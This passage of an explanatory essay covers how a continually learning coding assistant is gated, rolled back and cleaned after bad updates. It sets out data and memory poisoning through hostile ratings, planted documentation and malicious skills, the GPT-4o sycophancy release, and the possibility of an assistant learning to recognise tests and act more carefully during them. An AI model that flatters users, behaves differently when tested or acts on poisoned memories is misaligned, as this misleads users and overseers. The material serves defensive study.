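*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of catching a real rise. With *p*₁ = 0.01 and *p*₂ = 0.015, *n* is about 7,700 for each version, old and new.

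Suppose each of the 10,000 users has 20 interactions a day. If 5% of them get the new adapter, they produce about 2,100 interactions in five hours, and the test takes more than 18 hours. By then three more updates are waiting. The operator can either test every update on about a fifth of all users or release once a day. Daily releases seem better because they keep the exposed group at 500 people and leave time for some slower signs of trouble to appear, such as a user undoing an edit the next morning. However, they make the training feedback staler, which Cursor releases so often to avoid.

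The formula assumes that interactions are independent, but one engineer with a broken project can produce 20 failures in a day. The operator should assign each user to a single version and account for this clustering, which raises the number of interactions needed.

A staged release will catch an assistant that has become noticeably worse for many people, but not rare harms. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.5 failures per 10,000 interactions takes about 785,000 interactions per group, or 78 days at 5% of traffic. A staged release won't catch an assistant that writes unsafe code for a single obscure library, so that library needs its own fixed tests.

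### What happens after 1,752 tests

Suppose the operator keeps an update only if a test finds an improvement at the 5% significance level. If none of the year's 1,752 updates helps, about 88 will still pass by chance (1,752 × 0.05). Some of these will be slightly harmful, and later updates will build on them.

The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false pass in the year to at most 5%. But in the staged-release example, it would raise the number of interactions needed per group from 7,700 to about 25,000. An operator who checks the results every hour and stops at the first good one further increases the chance of a false pass, because each check gives the update another chance to pass by luck.

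*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) deals with the second problem by turning the test into a series of bets. The gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and ignores any task where both succeed or both fail. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and, on each remaining task, bets half of what it has that the new version is the one that succeeded. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The gate accepts the update if the money reaches 20, which takes eight wins if there are no losses, or ten if there is one. If the new version is no better than the old one, the bets are at best fair, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the money ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20.

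Because the limit holds at every moment of the game, the operator can check the result after each task and stop as soon as the answer is clear. But the 5% applies to each update separately, so the theorem alone would allow the same 88 of 1,752 worthless updates through.

In tests, PACE accepted far fewer changes than a common rule that keeps any change with a higher score on the same 40 practice problems. ZayxShawn used small Qwen2.5 models to solve school maths problems while another model proposed changes to their prompts. In one experiment, the only large improvement available was removing a bad instruction. The common rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not help. PACE accepted only the real improvement. In another experiment, with no large improvement to find, the common rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model's score fell by 4.9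 percentage points. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run. Each condition had three to five runs, and the experiments tested only changes to prompts.

#### Limiting errors over a whole year

*SGM* (2025), short for Statistical Gödel Machine, is a gate that limits the chance of accepting any worthless change during an entire run by spreading a fixed error budget over all the tests. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on that gate and logs each decision with the amount of budget it used, so that an auditor can check the sums. The gate may also select no version. Its practical value is still unclear because Sengupta left it out of the live test on software bugs to save time. The improvement in that test, from 29 to 34 solved bugs out of 52 with the best model, therefore cannot be attributed to the gate.

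A limit on even one mistake becomes very strict over 1,752 tests. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the expected share of accepted updates that do unacceptable harm. Their gate, TRUST, uses the same kind of betting but changes how much money an update has to win. With a total error budget *q*, equal spending over *T* updates and *R* updates accepted so far, the next one must reach

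*T* / [*q*(*R* + 1)]

With *q* = 0.10 and *T* = 1,752, the first update must meet a threshold of 17,520. After 100 acceptances, the threshold for the next update falls to 173, because one mistake among 101 accepted updates is a small share. A language model can assign more of the budget to updates that look promising, but it must do so before it sees the test results, so a poor guess can't invalidate the guarantee.

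Gao and colleagues compared gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. The updates changed the agents' prompts and tools but not their weights. With the common rule, 45.6% of accepted updates made no improvement or did harm, compared with 2.8% with TRUST. The largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 5 percentage points with the common rule and 0.05 with TRUST.

TRUST allows a small loss per update, and small losses can add up. If the tolerance is 0.5 points, 20 updates that each lose 0.4 points all stay within the rule but together lose eight points. *SGM* cites research on this problem in medical software, where it is called bio-creep. The remedy is to compare each candidate with a fixed earlier version as well as the current one.

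All these gates weaken when the process that writes updates has already learned from the test tasks. TRUST corrects for this bias by an amount the operator chooses, and its guarantee fails if the true bias exceeds that amount. *Propose, Don't Judge* (2026), which concerns agents that search for investment signals, solves the problem more cleanly by scoring each candidate only on data that arrived after its submission. The coding assistant receives new sessions all day, so its operator could freeze an adapter and score it on the next few hours of work. Hostile users can supply some of that work, though, so the fixed tests are still necessary.

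### Do strict gates throw away good lessons?

Gates that check updates do reject some real improvements. In a version of the PACE experiment where the available improvement was smaller, at 18 percentage points, the gate captured 14 of those points. The common rule captured all 18, but 17% of the changes it accepted were harmful. A more cautious gate that corrected for repeated tests missed the improvement entirely at its strictest setting.

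PACE's fixed bet makes it reject more real improvements than necessary. It stakes half its money on each disagreement between the old and new versions, so its total tends to grow only if the new version wins more than 63% of them. An update that wins 60% is a real improvement, but the gate will usually reject it, however many test cases are added. A smaller stake would let such updates through, given enough test cases. TRUST finished with higher scores than the other statistical gates while accepting few bad updates, which suggests that much of the loss from rejected improvements comes from the design of particular gates.

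Rare lessons are harder to check with a gate that measures average performance, because they barely change the average. Suppose a correct lesson fixes a bug that affects one interaction in 10,000. The overall failure rate falls from 1% to 0.99%, and confirming this would take about 15 million interactions per group. But if the operator writes test cases for that particular bug, eight wins in a row are enough to confirm the fix under PACE. The operator still needs a broad test to check that the lesson doesn't harm anything else.

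An engineer's correction can also go into her own memory immediately but reach the shared skills or the adapter only after confirmation. For most lessons, the gate then causes a delay only for other users.

Quotas, medians and noise all favour the majority, so they are most likely to lose a lesson that a single expert knows and most users get wrong. No statistical setting will fix this, so someone qualified has to review reports that contradict the majority. An operator that removes human review to keep up with a five-hour update cycle will lose these lessons.

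### Evaluations that expire

Even a thorough safety evaluation describes only the version that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that the usual practice of testing before release is therefore inadequate. Its example is also a coding assistant, whose behaviour can change in several ways without an attacker. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have a good reason, so it gradually refuses less. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave more carefully during them.

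The essay proposes limiting how far a system may drift from its evaluated state, logging what it learns, separating the parts that learn from the parts that hold safety behaviour, and having regulators monitor it continuously. It says that none of these measures is fully developed. It also said in January 2026 that learning of this kind was still some way off for frontier models. Cursor described its five-hour updates two months later, so the problem is already a practical one, at least for coding agents.

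Even with frozen weights, an agent that has accumulated five weeks of false notes behaves differently from the one that passed the test, so its evaluation has expired. The essay should account for this where it treats memory as the easy case because someone can delete a harmful document. It should also base any limit on drift on behaviour, because a backdoor may need only a small change to the weights, while a large change may be harmless. The coding assistant's operator could repeat the full evaluation every 30 days, and sooner if the refusal rate on a fixed set of dangerous requests falls by two percentage points.

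Statistical certificates also need expiry dates. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a certificate of reliability that stays valid however often a team checks the data. The software keeps a certificate in force after issuing it, and in one test the certificate stayed in force through 340 consecutive failures. This was mathematically sound because the certificate covered only the evidence up to the moment of issue, but a customer would reasonably take it to mean that the agent still works.

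### Rules on changes after release

According to the Oxford essay, current AI rules assume a clear line between development and deployment. The EU AI Act does rely on such a line, but it also explicitly provides for systems that keep learning. Under Article 43, the provider of a high-risk system must have it assessed again after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned before the first assessment and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against data poisoning.

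These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding assistant is not on the high-risk list, but it could fall under the Act's employment category if the operator sold it as a way to rate engineers' performance.

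American medical-device law has a more detailed version of the same idea. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application each time. In guidance first completed in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The guidance covers both automatic updates and those that people install.

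The law doesn't apply to the coding assistant, but its operator could write the same kind of plan. The plan would allow changes to the shared adapter but not to the assistant's permissions or tools. Every version would have to pass the security tests, score no more than half a point below the version that evaluators approved, and run for a day with 500 users before the rest receive it. The FDA expects planned changes to be specific enough to test, so a plan to "learn from users" would be too vague.

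## Restoring an earlier state after a bad update

An update can pass every check and still do harm, so a plan for changes also needs a way to restore an earlier state. This is possible only if the operator has already saved the necessary versions and records. Researchers have paid little attention to rollback. Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, none of them from before 2025. None of the 435 reports how often recovery succeeds after corruption or what resources it requires.

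### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained the episode in two reports, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

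OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes related to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Neither report includes an experiment that separates the effects, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

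Most of the tests before release looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the new version because users had responded well. The A/B test was badly suited to detecting sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery.

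By Sunday, OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI lost little by rolling back GPT-4o, because it still had the previous version and had made only five major updates in about a year. In the five days from the start of the release to the end of the rollback, the coding assistant would have built 24 more updates on top of the bad one.

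Neither report mentions checking the memories that ChatGPT saved during those days. OpenAI found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases. If the flattering model recorded a user's rash plan as a settled goal, that memory could have survived the rollback and influenced the restored version.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also said that problems with behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, could now block a release even when the A/B results looked good. That last promise matters most, because OpenAI had released the update despite its testers' doubts. It is also the hardest to apply to the coding assistant, because few experts can evaluate a new version every five hours.

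### What the operator needs beforehand

A saved adapter is only part of a version. The assistant's behaviour also depends on the base model, the shared prompt and the skills, and its next update depends on the replay buffer and any reward model. If the operator restores an old adapter but leaves hostile examples in the buffer, the assistant will learn from them again in the next update. The operator should therefore save these parts together, or at least record which of them belonged to each version, and stop all learning before restoring anything.

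The operator also needs to record, for every update, the sessions and accounts it drew on, the order of the batches, the training settings and the version it started from. Without this record, the operator can restore an earlier version but can't remove one attacker's contribution alone.

Tests have to stay the same long enough for the operator to compare versions. Suppose version 460 recommends an insecure setting and version 1 doesn't. The operator can run the same test on version 230, then keep testing the middle of whichever half contains the change. Finding the first version that fails takes about nine tests.

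The first version to fail a test may not be the first poisoned one. In the earlier example, hostile ratings multiplied the odds of an insecure suggestion by 1.2 with each update, starting from a 5% chance. A test that fails a version only when the chance reaches 20% would pass the first eight poisoned versions. The operator should look for hostile data in the updates before the first failure, then restore a version from before that data arrived.

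Finally, a designated person on duty needs the authority to act without waiting for a meeting. If learning is paused for a day, the assistant misses about five updates, so a single credible report should be enough to justify a pause. Restoring an earlier state loses more learning, and could require a failed security test or a harmful suggestion that an engineer has reproduced. The operator can set targets in advance for how long restoration may take and how much learning it may lose, then rehearse a restoration on a private copy to see whether it meets them. Ding and colleagues found no such targets in the research they surveyed.

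### Four ways to undo harm

| Operation | What it undoes | What it requires | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a whole checkpoint | Every lesson since that version, good or bad | The saved version and the parts that go with it | Separate memories, and the results of past actions |
| Remove one adapter or memory | The lessons in that item | Separate storage for each item | Anything the system made from it |
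| Retrain without suspect data | The direct influence of that data | The other sessions, the training settings and a list of suspects | The influence of attackers nobody identified |
| Compensate for past actions | Some of the harm outside the system | A log of actions, and permission to act again | Anything irreversible, such as a disclosed secret |

A serious incident may need all four. Removing a single adapter is easy if the operator trained it separately, for example for one company. The operator can't remove update 400 from the shared adapter in the same way. They could subtract that update's change to the weights, but later updates started from the changed weights and would probably have been different without that change. The result would be a version that nobody has trained or tested.

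### Sixty updates to discard or replay

Suppose hostile ratings from 50 accounts enter the shared adapter at update 400. The operator discovers them 12.5 days later, when update 460 is due. The last clean version is 399, and 60 updates have followed it.

Restoring version 399 is quick, because the servers only have to load a small adapter, but it discards everything the assistant learned in those 12.5 days. At 20 interactions per user per day, the 60 updates drew on about 2.5 million interactions. The 50 hostile accounts supplied about 12,500 of them, or 0.5%, so the rollback would also discard what the assistant learned from the 99.5% that were honest.

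The alternative is to start again from version 399 and repeat the 60 updates without the suspect accounts' data. Each update builds on the one before, so extra machines can't run them all at once. If training takes one hour of each five-hour cycle, the 60 updates take 60 hours, and 12 more batches arrive in that time. The same machines would catch up after about 75 hours, including the time to process new batches. If training takes the full five hours, they will never catch up unless the operator uses faster hardware or combines several batches into one update.

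Even a perfect replay doesn't produce the adapter that would have existed without the attack, because the honest users were reacting to replies from poisoned versions. An engineer who accepted the insecure setting without noticing also trained the assistant to suggest it, and her account isn't among the 50. The operator should leave out every session in which the assistant suggested that setting, regardless of the user. The remaining sessions still contain replies from versions 400 to 459, but training like Cursor's needs reactions to the current version. Correction formulas can allow for small differences between versions but become less reliable as the differences grow.

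It is usually best to restore version 399 at once and run the replay in the background. The replayed adapter is a new version, so it has to pass the release tests like any other. If it fails, or if the replay takes too much compute, the operator can accept losing what the assistant learned after version 399. Users will probably teach it many of the same lessons again over the next two weeks.

### How many versions to keep

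A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 TB at two bytes per weight. Saving all of it after each of the year's 1,752 updates would take about 3,500 TB. An adapter with 100 million weights takes up 200 MB, so a year of adapters would take about 350 GB, which fits on a laptop. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing the full year would cost about $70,000 a month for the complete models and $7 a month for the adapters.

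An operator that trains full weights will have to delete most old versions. A reasonable schedule keeps recent versions close together and older ones further apart:

| Age of the version | What to keep | Number kept |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Every version | 144 |
| 31 to 90 days | One a day | 60 |
| 91 days to a year | One a week | 39 |

That makes 243 versions, or 486 TB of full models, which cuts storage by 86%. When the operator chooses which version from a day or week to keep, it should pick one that has been through the full safety evaluation. The drawback of this schedule is that if the operator discovers after four months that an update was bad, the nearest clean version may be up to a week older than necessary, which means losing up to 33 more updates.

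Operators should keep every version for longer than they usually take to notice a problem. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent Hermes keeps at most 20 snapshots of a project's files by default. That limit would cover only about four days of the coding assistant's updates, so version 399 would have been deleted more than a week before anyone needed it.

Thinning out old adapters saves only about 300 GB, so storage cost doesn't justify it. Privacy may, since restoring an old version can bring deleted data back. An adapter also works only with the base model it was trained on. If the operator moves to a new base model in June, it can't use the adapters from May unless it also keeps the old base model.

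Replay requires the sessions from those 60 updates as well as the saved versions. If the operator deleted sessions after seven days, a full replay would be impossible for an attack that took 12.5 days to find.

### Finding the data responsible

So far the example has assumed that the operator knows which 50 accounts to exclude, but often it has only a bad answer and a large set of training data. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that works backwards from one successful attack. It groups training examples by their effect on the model's weights, then tests what happens when the model unlearns a group. If the attack still works, the tool rules that group out. It repeats this with smaller groups until only the likely poison remains.

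Shan and colleagues report precision above 98.4% and recall above 96.8% across the attacks they tested. At those rates, the tool would find about 194 of 200 poisoned examples and wrongly flag about three legitimate ones. It also remained effective against four countermeasures designed to mislead it. But the experiments used image and malware classifiers, each trained on a fixed dataset. The coding assistant's data arrives in sequence, and later examples depend on what it learned from earlier ones, so the operator can't assume the same accuracy.

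Later work traces participants instead of individual examples, which is closer to what the operator needs. In federated learning, many devices each compute an update from their own data, and a server combines them. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) present FLForensics, which they describe as the first such method for federated learning. They argue that defences during training often fail when participants' data differ greatly or many participants are malicious. Both conditions could apply to the coding assistant, whose users work in different languages and can open extra accounts.

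Wrongly excluding a few honest accounts does little harm to most of what the agent learns. If the operator excludes 500 accounts instead of 50, it loses 5% of the feedback. Rare topics are an exception, because those 500 accounts may include everyone who uses a certain library.

#### Retraining from stored updates

In *FedRecover*, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) address the next step, rebuilding a model once the operator has a list of malicious participants. They point out that a server often can't return to a clean version because it doesn't know when the attack began. It can restart training without the malicious participants, but then every honest phone has to repeat all its work.

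FedRecover avoids most of that work by estimating it. During normal training, the server stores the shared model and each participant's update from every round. During recovery it starts from a fresh model, leaves out the malicious participants, and estimates what each of the others would have sent:

estimated update = stored update + *H* × (recovered weights − original weights)

*H* describes how a participant's update changes as the weights change. The server approximates *H* from the stored history. Suppose the model has a single weight, *H* is 1, and an honest participant's stored update was 2 when the weight was 5. If the recovered model's weight is 4 at the same point in training, the estimated update is 2 + 1 × (4 − 5) = 1.

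Small errors in these estimates can build up over many rounds. The server therefore requests exact updates in the first few rounds, the last few, and at regular intervals in between. It also requests one whenever an estimate looks unusually large.

In one test on handwritten digits, 40 malicious participants had planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover cut the backdoor's success rate to 1% and left the model with a 7% error rate. Full retraining gave the same results, but participants did 88% less work on average with FedRecover. Recovery still worked when the list of malicious participants contained some mistakes. Cao and colleagues prove that the recovered model stays close to a fully retrained one, but the proof assumes a smooth loss function with only one minimum, which neural networks don't have.

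The coding assistant's operator already holds the sessions, so it could repeat the updates exactly and would use FedRecover only to save computation. Storing each user's contribution to every update would be expensive. If 5,000 users contribute to an update and each contribution is as large as the 200 MB adapter, one update needs 1 TB of history and a year needs about 1.75 PB. Each stored contribution would also show, without any noise, how one person's sessions changed the model. FedRecover also assumes that the honest participants' data would have been the same without the attack, which is false when the poisoned model helped write that data.

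### Following a bad note through memory

The operator has to repair the users' memories separately. If each note is labelled with the assistant version that wrote it, the operator can list the notes from versions 400 to 459, quarantine the ones about the poisoned topic and have the restored assistant rewrite them from the original sessions.

A false note that came from a document needs a different search. In the earlier example, a line in a library's documentation led the assistant to note, falsely, that an engineer turns off certificate checks. Suppose the assistant used that note in a summary of her preferences, then used the summary when it wrote a skill for network connections. A lineage graph stores each of these items as a point and draws an arrow from every source to whatever the assistant made from it. The operator can follow the arrows from the documentation to the note, the summary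 and the skill. Ding and colleagues describe a repair method that first withdraws everything derived from the source, then restores only the items that pass a check and no longer depend on anything withdrawn.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, use the graph in the other direction, to decide whether an agent may act on a note. Their software signs every memory entry, records its writer and sources, and adds the entry to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Deleting an entry adds a signed marker and leaves the old log entry in place, so investigators can still see that something was there. Each link from a source *p* to a new entry *c* has a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the source influenced the entry. Trust runs from 0 for trusted to 3 for outside material, and

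trust(*c*) = the highest trust score of any source *p* with *w*(*p*, *c*) above *τ*

where *τ* is a threshold that the operator chooses. An entry therefore stays untrusted as long as every link back to an untrusted source is above the threshold. When the agent proposes a sensitive action, such as a payment, the software checks the entries behind it and can refuse the action, ask the user or substitute a value from a trusted source.

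The hard part is estimating the weights. Suppose the first summary of a web page has a weight of 0.9 and each further summary has 0.7 times the weight of the one before. The five links then have weights of 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.30, the fifth link is ignored. By default the software treats an entry with no strong source as trusted, so a malicious instruction would become trusted after five rewrites. A threshold of 0.10 would prevent this. The simplest option is to give every note the agent had in view a weight of 1, which keeps all those links but also marks many harmless notes as untrusted.

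In Ouyang and Hou's main test, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of attack, while checking signatures alone stopped one. The attacks and the agent's responses were scripted, so this result confirms that the rules work as designed but does not measure how well they work with a real model. In trials with GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent took the harmful action in 5 of 20 attempts without protection and in none with MemLineage. With so few attempts, the true rate under MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

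Other systems are less useful for repair after a long delay. *MAP-Graph* (2026) traces a summary back to a poisoned source and can block an action that depends on it. But it starts a new graph for each task, so it would have no link to documentation that the assistant read five weeks earlier.

Gaps in the record are a more general problem. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) notes that a monitor can follow a memory when the agent calls a tool to retrieve it. In attacks such as MINJA, the surrounding software puts the record into the model's context without a tool call, so a monitor that watches only tool calls misses it. The coding assistant's operator should therefore log everything that enters the context. Ding and colleagues add that a system which merges notes into summaries without recording their sources destroys the links a repair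 would need.

### Actions that a restored agent repeats

Many agents also save the state of a task in progress, so that a user can rewind after a mistake or the software can resume after a crash. Restoring that state can repeat actions that have already taken effect elsewhere. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Ding and colleagues' warning about recovery, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank pays. The agent then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt, and the service returns a faulty reply that crashes the agent. The software restores the task to the moment before the payment. The agent pays again with a new reference number, so Bob receives $1,000 in total.

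Banks guard against accidentally repeated requests by ignoring a second request with the same reference. This works for ordinary programs, which send the same request again when they retry, but a language model writes a new request that may differ from the old one even with the model's randomness set to zero.

Zheng and colleagues tested one model with a simulated bank and placed the saved state just before a payment. All ten restored tasks made a duplicate payment, while none of ten uninterrupted tasks did. This is strong evidence that duplicates happen when a task fails at that moment, but it doesn't show how often real tasks fail then. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated or stale actions for 12 agent products and frameworks, and none of the 12 guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once.

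Restoring an earlier state can also restore permissions that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use approval code. An employee lets the agent delete the data, rewinds it to just after the approval, and tells it to delete a different customer's data. In tests, both attempts to reuse a code succeeded when the server checked only that the code was genuine, but the server refused every attempt when it kept a list of used codes.

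Ding and colleagues give the same warning about revoked permissions, which this experiment did not test. The same precaution would cover them. Permissions should stay on a live server that the agent must check before each action, and saved states should not include them.

#### Why the order of saving doesn't help

Changing when the agent records its progress does not make recovery reliable. If the agent pays first and records the payment afterwards, a crash in between leads to a second payment, whereas if it records the payment first, a crash means that the payment is never made. Wu and colleagues tried both orders in 96 workflows with payments, messages and other lasting changes, and interrupted each one between the two steps. Recovery failed in 90 cases with the action first and in 93 with the record first.

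The solution requires support from the service at the other end. Ordinary software, not the model, should create the reference number from the approved payment and save it before sending anything. After a crash, the agent retries with the saved number, and the bank recognises the repeat. For services that don't recognise repeats, the software can keep its own log outside the restored state and check with the service whether the action happened before trying again. Zheng and colleagues propose having a second language model compare each new request with such a log, return the old result for a repeat, and block a request whose purpose had changed. They have not built this, and the second model could also make mistakes.

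#### Restoring only some of the parts

Restoring only part of an agent's state can be dangerous even when no action is repeated. In an attack that Wu and colleagues carried out on Hermes, the agent removed malware from a project and recorded that the clean files had passed a scan. A malicious skill then caused an error, and the user restored the files from before the clean-up. The agent's memory still contained the passed scan, so it released the infected version. The attack worked without forging the scan or tampering with the saved files. The coding assistant's operator can prevent this by attaching every test result to a fingerprint of the exact files tested, so that the result is no longer valid when the files change.

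Wu and colleagues looked for such mismatches in 1,735 runs of ordinary tasks across five agent systems. In 67% of the runs, restoring a randomly chosen saved state left out something the agent needed. They counted any difference that could change the task's outcome, so this figure measures hazards, not successful attacks. Records of outside actions were lost in only 2.3% of runs, mainly because few of the tasks involved outside services. An agent that handles payments all day would have many more chances to lose such records.

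The same problems can arise when the operator switches the whole service back to version 399, because thousands of tasks may be running. Letting each task finish on a poisoned version prolongs the harm, but restarting them all from saved states could repeat actions already taken. As a compromise, the operator can pause each task before its next outside action, load the restored adapter, and check the log of completed actions before continuing.

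#### Compensation

The assistant may have written the insecure logging setting into hundreds of projects during those 12.5 days, and restoring its adapter won't remove the setting from them. Database engineers have long handled steps they can't simply reverse by pairing each one with a second action that makes up for it, such as a refund for a payment. Ding and colleagues found a few agent systems that borrow this idea. The approach works only if someone has prepared the second action. A company can replace a leaked password, but some harms, such as the leak of a trade secret, have no such remedy.

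To find projects with the insecure setting, the operator could search its log for every change that versions 400 to 459 made to a logging configuration. It could then tell the affected users and offer each a correction to review. Editing their projects silently would be a mistake, since some users may have fixed the setting themselves or built other code around it.

The operator may also no longer have permission to make the repair. An agent may have to undo an action after the authority for it has lapsed, which Ding and colleagues list among the open problems. If a user has disconnected her repository, the assistant should not use its old access, even to remove its own mistake. The operator has to send her the correction and let her decide what to do with it.

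## Removing one person's data from everything learned

Rollback undoes everything an agent learned after a certain moment. A user who closes an account wants only their own data removed, but from every version, with everyone else's lessons left in place. When the engineer told the coding assistant about his chemotherapy, the information reached the session log, a note in the memory the assistant keeps for him, a shared skill that avoids Thursday releases, and the shared adapter. An agent that resets after every task would lose all of this automatically. For agents that keep what they learn, Ding and colleagues treat it as a basic requirement that a deletion extend from the source to whatever the agent made from it.

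### Four meanings of "deleted"

A company that says it has deleted the engineer's data might mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The source is gone | A search of logs, replay buffer and backups for his records | Everything made from the source |
| The agent no longer uses it | Tasks where the fact would change the answer, compared with an agent that never had it | The stored text |
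| Derived records are gone | Complete lineage, a check of every item on it, and attempts to reconstruct the fact | Influence on the weights |
| The weights no longer reflect it | A record of retraining without the data, or a comparison with a model retrained that way | Copies outside the system |

Stopping an agent from using a person's data is the easiest option to arrange and the easiest to mistake for erasure. In Reglos, a memory system that Lin and colleagues review, a request to forget a fact adds a marker called a tombstone, and the agent is instructed to avoid any fact marked this way. The tests measured only whether the agent avoided the fact, not whether copies remained in summaries, backups or weights. In another study that Lin and colleagues cite, a filter blocked a revoked company policy, but records the agent had derived from it kept affecting decisions.

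AfterDeleteBench, also in their survey, measures what remains after deletion by comparing each simulated user with a twin whose history never contained the secret. It used 200 pairs and a model with fixed weights. After exact deletion of the source alone, the secret could still be reconstructed in 73.5% of cases, the agent saved it to memory again in 73.5%, and it became active again later in 51%. Blocking the agent from saving the secret again stopped the new memories, but the secret still became active later in 68% of cases. Removing or rebuilding everything on the recorded lineage brought all three rates to zero, the same as for the twins. The test supplied complete lineage, which few real systems have.

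### Exact unlearning

*ERASER* (2023) divides unlearning methods into exact ones, which match retraining from scratch, and approximate ones, which give up exactness to save computation and memory. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines unlearning as exact if training on the data and then unlearning it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without the data.

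Differential privacy only limits a person's influence on the model, while exact unlearning requires that influence to be zero. Setting *ε* to zero would achieve that, but the model could then learn nothing from anyone's data.

Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), makes retraining cheaper by limiting how far each record's influence can spread:

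1. Split the data into parts called shards, with each record in only one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange between them.
3. Feed each model its shard in slices, and save its state before adding each slice.
4. Combine the models' answers, for example by majority vote.
5. When someone asks for deletion, go back to the state saved before that person's slice and retrain only that model.

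For the coding assistant, the operator would put all of a user's sessions in the same shard. If a user's 200 sessions were spread at random over 20 shards, every shard would almost certainly contain some of them, and deleting that user's data would mean retraining everything.

#### What a deletion costs

Suppose the 10,000 users contribute equal amounts of data, the operator has 20 shards of 500 users, and training on everything costs $100,000. Retraining one shard costs $5,000. When *K* users leave and the operator handles their requests together, the expected amount of data to retrain on is

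*N* × [1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*] − *K*

where *N* is the number of users and *S* the number of shards. The term (1 − 1/*S*)^*K* is the chance that a given shard contains none of the people leaving.

| Users leaving, handled together | Share of the data to retrain on | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $5,000 |
| 10 | 40% | $40,000 |
| 60 | 95% | $95,000 |
| 90 | 98% | $98,000 |

If three users leave each day, removing their data in one batch at the end of the month costs about $98,000, almost as much as full retraining. Daily batches remove the data sooner but cost about $14,200 each, or $427,000 a month. Slices reduce the average cost of a single request by at most a third, from $5,000 to about $3,300.

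In Bourtoule and colleagues' experiments, sharding also stopped saving time once there were more than about three requests per shard. They considered this acceptable because the usual rate of removal requests, estimated from Google's experience, is around one in a million data points. An assistant that loses 1% of its users a month would far exceed that rate.

Smaller shards also make weaker models. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast, and top-five accuracy, which counts how often the correct label is among the model's top five guesses, fell by 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on public data reduced the drop in accuracy. In a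 test with ten shards on a smaller collection, accuracy fell by about four points for the top guess and less than one for the top five. The coding assistant is closer to this case because its adapter also starts from a trained base model.

Taking a vote among 20 models requires fairly little compute for a classifier, but an assistant that writes code would have to run 20 adapters for every token and average their probabilities. Anything else trained on users' data, such as a reward model, needs the same treatment. Bourtoule and colleagues tried training a model to choose which shard's answer to use, but rejected the approach partly because that model might also need retraining after deletions.

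#### Why a sequence of updates makes it harder

Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. If the engineer's remark entered the adapter at update 400 and he leaves after update 1,752, exact removal without shards means returning to version 399 and repeating 1,353 updates. At an hour each, that takes 56 days. Replay makes removal harder if later updates used his old sessions again.

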